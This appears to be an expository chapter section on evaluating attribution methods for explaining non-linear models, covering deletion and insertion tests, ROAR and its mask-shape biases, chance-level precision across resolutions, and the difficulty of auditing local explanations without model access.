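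In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) convert the weights of a local linear surrogate into a pattern that suppresses credit given to features unrelated to the target. They report that their method consistently outperformed others on *XAI-TRIS*, with fewer false positives. This helps users who want to find features related to the target, but it could make the explanation a less complete account of what the model used.

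### Tests that delete features

Without ground truth, researchers often test an attribution by removing or restoring features and measuring how the model's output changes. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first, and a faster fall in the output counts as better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-scoring features first, and a faster rise counts as better. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under the output curve.

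The two tests can give opposite results for the same map. In the saturated model of the dog's face, any ten of the 100 face pixels are enough to bring the output to 1. Suppose a map ranks 90 of the face pixels first and the other ten last. In the insertion test, the output reaches 1 after ten pixels, which is almost a perfect result. In the deletion test, the output stays at 1 until only the last ten face pixels remain, which is about the worst possible result.

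A test that removes only a few scattered pixels can be too weak to distinguish attribution methods. Nishankar and colleagues found that faithfulness correlation barely separated the methods they compared. This measure removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the total score of the removed pixels. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, so the changes in output were probably small. They also used only 20 sets per image, and with so few, the correlation between two unrelated quantities typically differs from zero by about 0.23.

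A large fall in the output is ambiguous as well. The model may have lost its evidence, or it may be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in 2019 to deal with this problem:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Overwrite a fixed share of the pixels in each image, starting with those that have the highest scores.
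3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts as a better attribution.

The altered images are no longer unfamiliar to the new classifier, which was trained on them, but the maps explain the original classifier. Suppose every picture contains two copies of the same clue and the original classifier uses only one. A perfect map identifies that copy for removal, and the new classifier learns to use the other. Its accuracy stays high, so the perfect map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues themselves noted this risk from redundant features.

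Rong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the shape of the mask can also reveal the label. Suppose the maps for cats always remove a block on the left and the maps for dogs a block on the right. The new classifier can then infer the original prediction from the block's position, even if no trace of the animal remains. If the original classifier was right 90 per cent of the time, the new one can be too, and ROAR will rate the maps as useless although they removed all the evidence. Rong and colleagues proposed a variant, ROAD, to reduce this leakage.

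### Why blurring can improve a ROAR score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe a bias that favours maps with large, solid patches. They removed either random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species, then trained a new classifier. Neither choice uses any information about a model, but the accuracies are very different:

| Share of image removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
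|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing scattered pixels does little damage to accuracy because the surviving neighbours of a missing pixel look much like it, whereas a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head. ROAR therefore rates a random rectangle covering half the image as a far better explanation than random pixels covering 90 per cent of it.

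Blurring makes the highest-scoring pixels clump together, so it should improve ROAR scores in the same way. Song and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to show that this improvement can't come from new information about the model. Let A be the original map of an image X, Ã the blurred map, and Z the model together with the attribution method that produced A. The blur uses nothing except A, so

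I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, because anyone who has the original map can blur it. The ROAR score, however, depends on how much information the altered image retains about the label, and the data processing inequality doesn't limit how blurring the map changes that amount.

They prove that a map's ROAR score can improve while its information about the model falls, using an example of two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the label equals the first pixel. Half the maps correctly show that the model relies on the first pixel, and half that it relies on the second. After the highest-scoring pixel is removed, a new classifier can still be right 75 per cent of the time. If a fixed map that always ranks the first pixel highest replaces every map, it carries no information about the model, yet accuracy falls to 50 per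 cent and the ROAR score improves. A fixed map that always ranks the second pixel highest would leave accuracy at 100 per cent. The example does not prove that blurring a map will usually improve its score.

Song and colleagues applied a slight Gaussian blur to nine kinds of attribution map on three image datasets, then removed 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels. Blurring lowered accuracy in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and a filter that replaces each score with the largest one nearby lowered it in 74. Under ROAD, the blur lowered accuracy in 78 comparisons and the filter in 76. Across the unblurred maps, the total variation of the mask alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the differences in accuracy.

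Some of the improvement from blurring may be genuine, because a blur can make the information already in a map easier to use, even though it can't add any. If a map marks the right region but has heavy pixel noise, the top 30 per cent of its pixels will be scattered over the image. After blurring, more of them may fall in the right region. The random rectangle had no such signal, so mask shape clearly matters, but we can't assume it explains the whole effect for real attributions. Song and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the total variation of the maps alongside their ROAR scores.

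### Chance levels at different resolutions

Any score should be compared with the score expected by chance, which often depends on resolution. If five of d features matter and an explanation picks five at random, its expected precision is 5/d, which is 10 per cent at 50 features and 0.5 per cent at 1,000. A method with a precision of 20 per cent is twice as good as chance at 50 features but 40 times as good at 1,000. If the relevant features instead fill a fifth of the image at every resolution, the precision expected by chance stays at 20 per cent.

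The same issue arises within a single benchmark. Before smoothing widens the edges, the relevant pixels in *XAI-TRIS* make up about 12.5 per cent of the image when both fixed shapes count as relevant, but only 1.6 per cent when one smaller shape moves around. Equal scores on the two tasks would reflect very different performance.

Ranking measures avoid this because their chance level is one half at any resolution, but a method can score well on them and still fail to identify the relevant features. Suppose there are five relevant features at d = 1,000, and a method ranks a relevant feature above an irrelevant one 95 per cent of the time. On average, about 50 of the 995 irrelevant features still rank above each relevant one, so the top five could all be irrelevant.

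Changing the resolution can also change the ground truth. In the earlier photograph with a 7 by 7 grid, suppose the 64 by 64 pixel object is offset from the grid by half a cell. One cell lies wholly inside the object, four are half covered and four are a quarter covered. The ground truth contains one, five or nine of the 49 cells, depending on whether we require full, at least half or any coverage. Chance precision is therefore 2, 10 or 18 per cent, whereas the object covers 8 per cent of the pixels.

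Averaging the reference map over the cells avoids the cut-off but still gives each resolution a different target. To compare resolutions fairly, we can convert all explanations to pixels, score them against the same pixel map, and report the chance score next to each result.

### Auditing explanations from outside

People who receive an explanation usually can't run any of these tests, because they have no access to the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what these people could achieve by pooling their decisions and explanations. There, an explanation consists of a region around the person's data and a simple rule, such as a linear classifier, meant to match the model inside that region. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. An auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have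 a local loss above some limit γ.

To check a rule, the auditor needs to find other people inside its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that if the number of people in the sample is at most

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least one third. Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also give a procedure that succeeds with about

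1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly like 1/λ, so a region a thousand times smaller requires about a thousand times as many people.

High dimension can make λ extremely small. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* gives an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres that are very close together, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. The paper proves that any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere, with a ball as its region, either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in that region or has a region containing at most a share 3^(1 − d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With ten features, this share is about one person in 20,000. With 50 features, it is one in 2 × 10²³, so the auditor will never find a second person to check.

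The spheres are an artificial case, and the spacing between them depends on d. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of photographs are also extremely local, since a heatmap for one image would hardly describe another, but they don't measure this. Their framework doesn't cover Shapley values, which don't come with a region. A small local loss also isn't enough to make an explanation trustworthy, because an explanation whose region contains only the applicant has zero loss but gives the applicant no new information.

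The auditor is limited mainly by having to wait for suitable people. If the auditor could query the model on any input, they could generate points inside the region. About 740 random points would be enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of d or λ. But the estimate would apply to the generated points, and the rule might fit real applicants better or worse.
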